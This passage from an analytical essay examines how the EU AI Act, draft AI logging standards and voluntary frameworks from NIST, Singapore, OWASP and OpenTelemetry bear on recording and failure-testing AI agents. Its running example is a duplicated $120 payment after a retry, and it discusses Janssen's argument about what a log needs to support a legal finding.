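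The amended Act may also help testers. Companies that supply tools or services for a high-risk system must agree in writing with its provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Tools publicly available under an open-source licence are exempt. In Limbo, the tool contract explained most of the variation in duplicates that a lookup could not prevent. A provider could use the written agreement to find out whether a ticket service accepts idempotency keys, how long it stores them, and how late a request can still take effect.

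When a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must also disclose known failure modes and give access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly stated that its system should not be made high-risk, and many vendors will presumably include such a statement.

Financial companies in the EU have a more explicit duty to test recovery. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires them to test at least once a year their plans for recovering computer systems. A bank's payment agent would presumably fall under those plans. But a bank could run the yearly test by switching to a backup data centre, without checking whether the agent charges a customer twice when a reply is lost.

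### Two logging standards

Formal standards are supposed to supply the detail that the AI Act leaves out. If a European standard passes the official procedure and the Commission accepts it for this purpose, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity. Authorities assume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they have reason to think otherwise. A company may comply in another way, but it must prove that its method is good enough.

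Two standards on logging are being developed. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, describes common capabilities for logging events in AI systems, sets requirements, and provides an information model (a shared description of what log entries contain and how they relate). Companies are meant to use it with a risk management system.

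ISO/IEC members voted on the draft of *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025) between November 2025 and February 2026, and the European standards body CEN handled it in parallel, according to the draft's cover. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the standard had just reached the final-draft stage. The standard does not appear to have been published since. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, still lists the European version as a final draft, and StandICT.eu still lists the international version as one, although such listings can lag behind publication.

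The other standard is European. BSI released the British draft, *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), subtitled "Part 1: Logging", for comment in May 2026. National bodies can still request substantial changes at this stage, known as the enquiry. Smith says both documents serve Article 12 and stresses that neither was final.

Both standards concern logging, so a rule about recovery tests wouldn't naturally belong in either, but they could make such tests easier to grade. If the final information model includes fields for retries, idempotency keys and approvals, a tester could use an ordinary log to check whether a resumed agent repeated a charge. Without those fields, a product could follow the standard and still produce the kind of record that misled the reader in the traceability test.

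### When a lawful log cannot settle a question

Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a log can satisfy the law on logging and still be unable to support a legal finding. The argument covers yes-or-no questions about particular events, such as whether protected data left a company or whether an agent had valid authority when it acted. Janssen says that to answer such a question, a record needs a typing, which assigns each event to the category that matters in law, and the relation between events on which the answer depends.

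The log might have two entries that bear on whether the agent had valid authority to charge the $120: "10:01, user 31 approved invoice 1047" and "10:02, charged $120, permitted".

1. In one possible history, user 31 was a manager with authority to approve such charges all day.
2. In another, the company withdrew that authority at 9:45, but the software kept accepting the user's approvals until 10:30.
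3. The log is identical in both histories.
4. Any method of reading the log must therefore give the same answer for both, and the answer is wrong for one of them.

A hash chain would not help, because it can only prove that nobody changed the two entries. The record would also need to show what authority user 31 had, what it covered, and whether it was still valid at 10:02. Both of Janssen's elements are necessary, because labeling user 31 as a manager does not show that the authority was valid at the time, and a record of valid authority is no use if nobody can tell what kind of action the authority covered.

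Janssen's main example has two agents in a financial company. One is allowed to read confidential files about a planned deal, and the other is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. Each action is permitted, so a log of permitted actions shows nothing wrong. The violation occurs if information from the files ends up in a message, and only a record of where the message's contents came from could show that. Even a detailed record would miss the leak if an employee read the information on one screen and typed it into another.

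The reasoning resembles Nian and colleagues' proof about missing fields, and both are nearly true by definition. The claim matters in practice only if real logs lack the necessary facts and auditors cannot find them elsewhere. In the example, the personnel department may have recorded that user 31 lost the authority at 9:45. An auditor with both records can settle the question if the two systems identify the user the same way and their clocks agree.

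Janssen acknowledges that the criterion would be trivial if deployed records already met it, and has designed an experiment to test this. Three panels of experts would judge the same cases. The first would get a plain log, the second would get the log and a graph of where information came from, and the third would get a record with both typing and relations. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions about relations, the criterion would be false or trivial in that setting. The July 2026 report has no results yet.

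The criterion also sets only a minimum for records, since a record can contain every type and relation and still be incomplete or dishonest. Janssen excludes robustness from the argument because it concerns behavior over many runs, so even an ideal log of one run would not replace a failure test.

### The case for leaving the design open

Lawmakers can reply that the Act sets outcomes and leaves the design to developers. Janssen partly agrees, conceding that Article 12 does not require a particular format, but the legal argument rests mainly on Article 14. If a log cannot show whether a person was able to intervene, the company cannot use it to prove that effective oversight was possible.

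One good reason for an open design is that an exam-scoring system and a surgical robot need different logs. A list of fields written into law in 2024 would have missed much of what agents now do, and standards are easier to revise than laws. A company that has to justify its own choices may also think harder about them than one that fills in a required list.

But an open design depends on someone supplying the detail before the duties apply. The EU postponed those duties largely because the standards were late, and the two logging standards still appear to be drafts. Lawmakers can also name specific fields when they consider the risk high enough, as they did for remote biometric systems, where the fields include the people who verified a result. They could write a similar short list for agents that move money. It might require the person who asked for an action, the person who approved it,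 and the key that links a retry to the original request.

The two positions lead to much the same advice for a company choosing a log format now. The law will probably not specify which fields to record, but the company will still need them if a customer, auditor or court asks what happened.

### Voluntary documents

These documents are voluntary, so none of them obliges anyone to inject faults. Companies can ignore them unless a customer or insurer insists on them, but the advice can still influence what companies do.

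In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to promote industry-led standards, open protocols for connecting agents, and research into agents' security and identity. Its early consultations covered how to secure agents and how to identify and authorize them when they act for someone. Good answers would help an auditor establish which agent sent the $120 charge and for whom, but not how the agent behaves when the payment service fails. NIST's older AI Risk Management Framework is more general, and Janssen notes that it does not specify what a record of a run should contain. Neither does ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organization manages its AI. Certification under that standard covers the organization's procedures, so it does not show that any particular log contains the information needed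 to answer a question.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a framework specifically for agents in January 2026. It advises companies to set limits on what an agent can do before deploying it, keep named people accountable, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life (including testing before deployment), and inform users of their own responsibilities. The framework addresses failure testing more directly than NIST's initiative, but companies choose which faults to test.

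The AI Security Verification Standard from OWASP, a security nonprofit, is more concrete and lists requirements that a reviewer can check one at a time. For agents, these include limits on run time and spending, and human approval for high-impact actions. A spending limit can contain the damage from an agent that keeps retrying a failed charge, but it would not prevent the second $120 charge, which is well within any sensible limit.

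OpenTelemetry's conventions cover only the format of traces. They define names for steps, such as invoking an agent or executing a tool, and for details like the tool's name and the type of error. Recording a tool call's inputs and result is optional, partly because they may contain sensitive data. A trace can therefore follow the conventions and show that the agent called a payment tool, but not how much the tool charged. Zhu and Pu's experiment with reduced traces suggests how much such omissions can matter.

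Software vendors are also proposing records. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) write that no widely adopted standard yet covers the provenance of agents' work. Their employer, JFrog, sells software for managing code releases and so has an interest in filling that gap. They propose a signed statement that links a finished piece of work, such as a code change or a resolved support case, to every agent session that contributed to it. If an agent crashed while processing an invoice, the statement could connect that run to the one that resumed the task, which separate logs might fail to do.

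The statement must name an accountable owner and the result, but naming the people who reviewed the work is optional. A company could adopt the format in full and still be unable to show who approved the $120 charge. Kainan and Hershman report no results from using the design. They also propose that a release system refuse any work whose record is missing or fails verification, which would give developers a reason to keep the records even where no law requires them.
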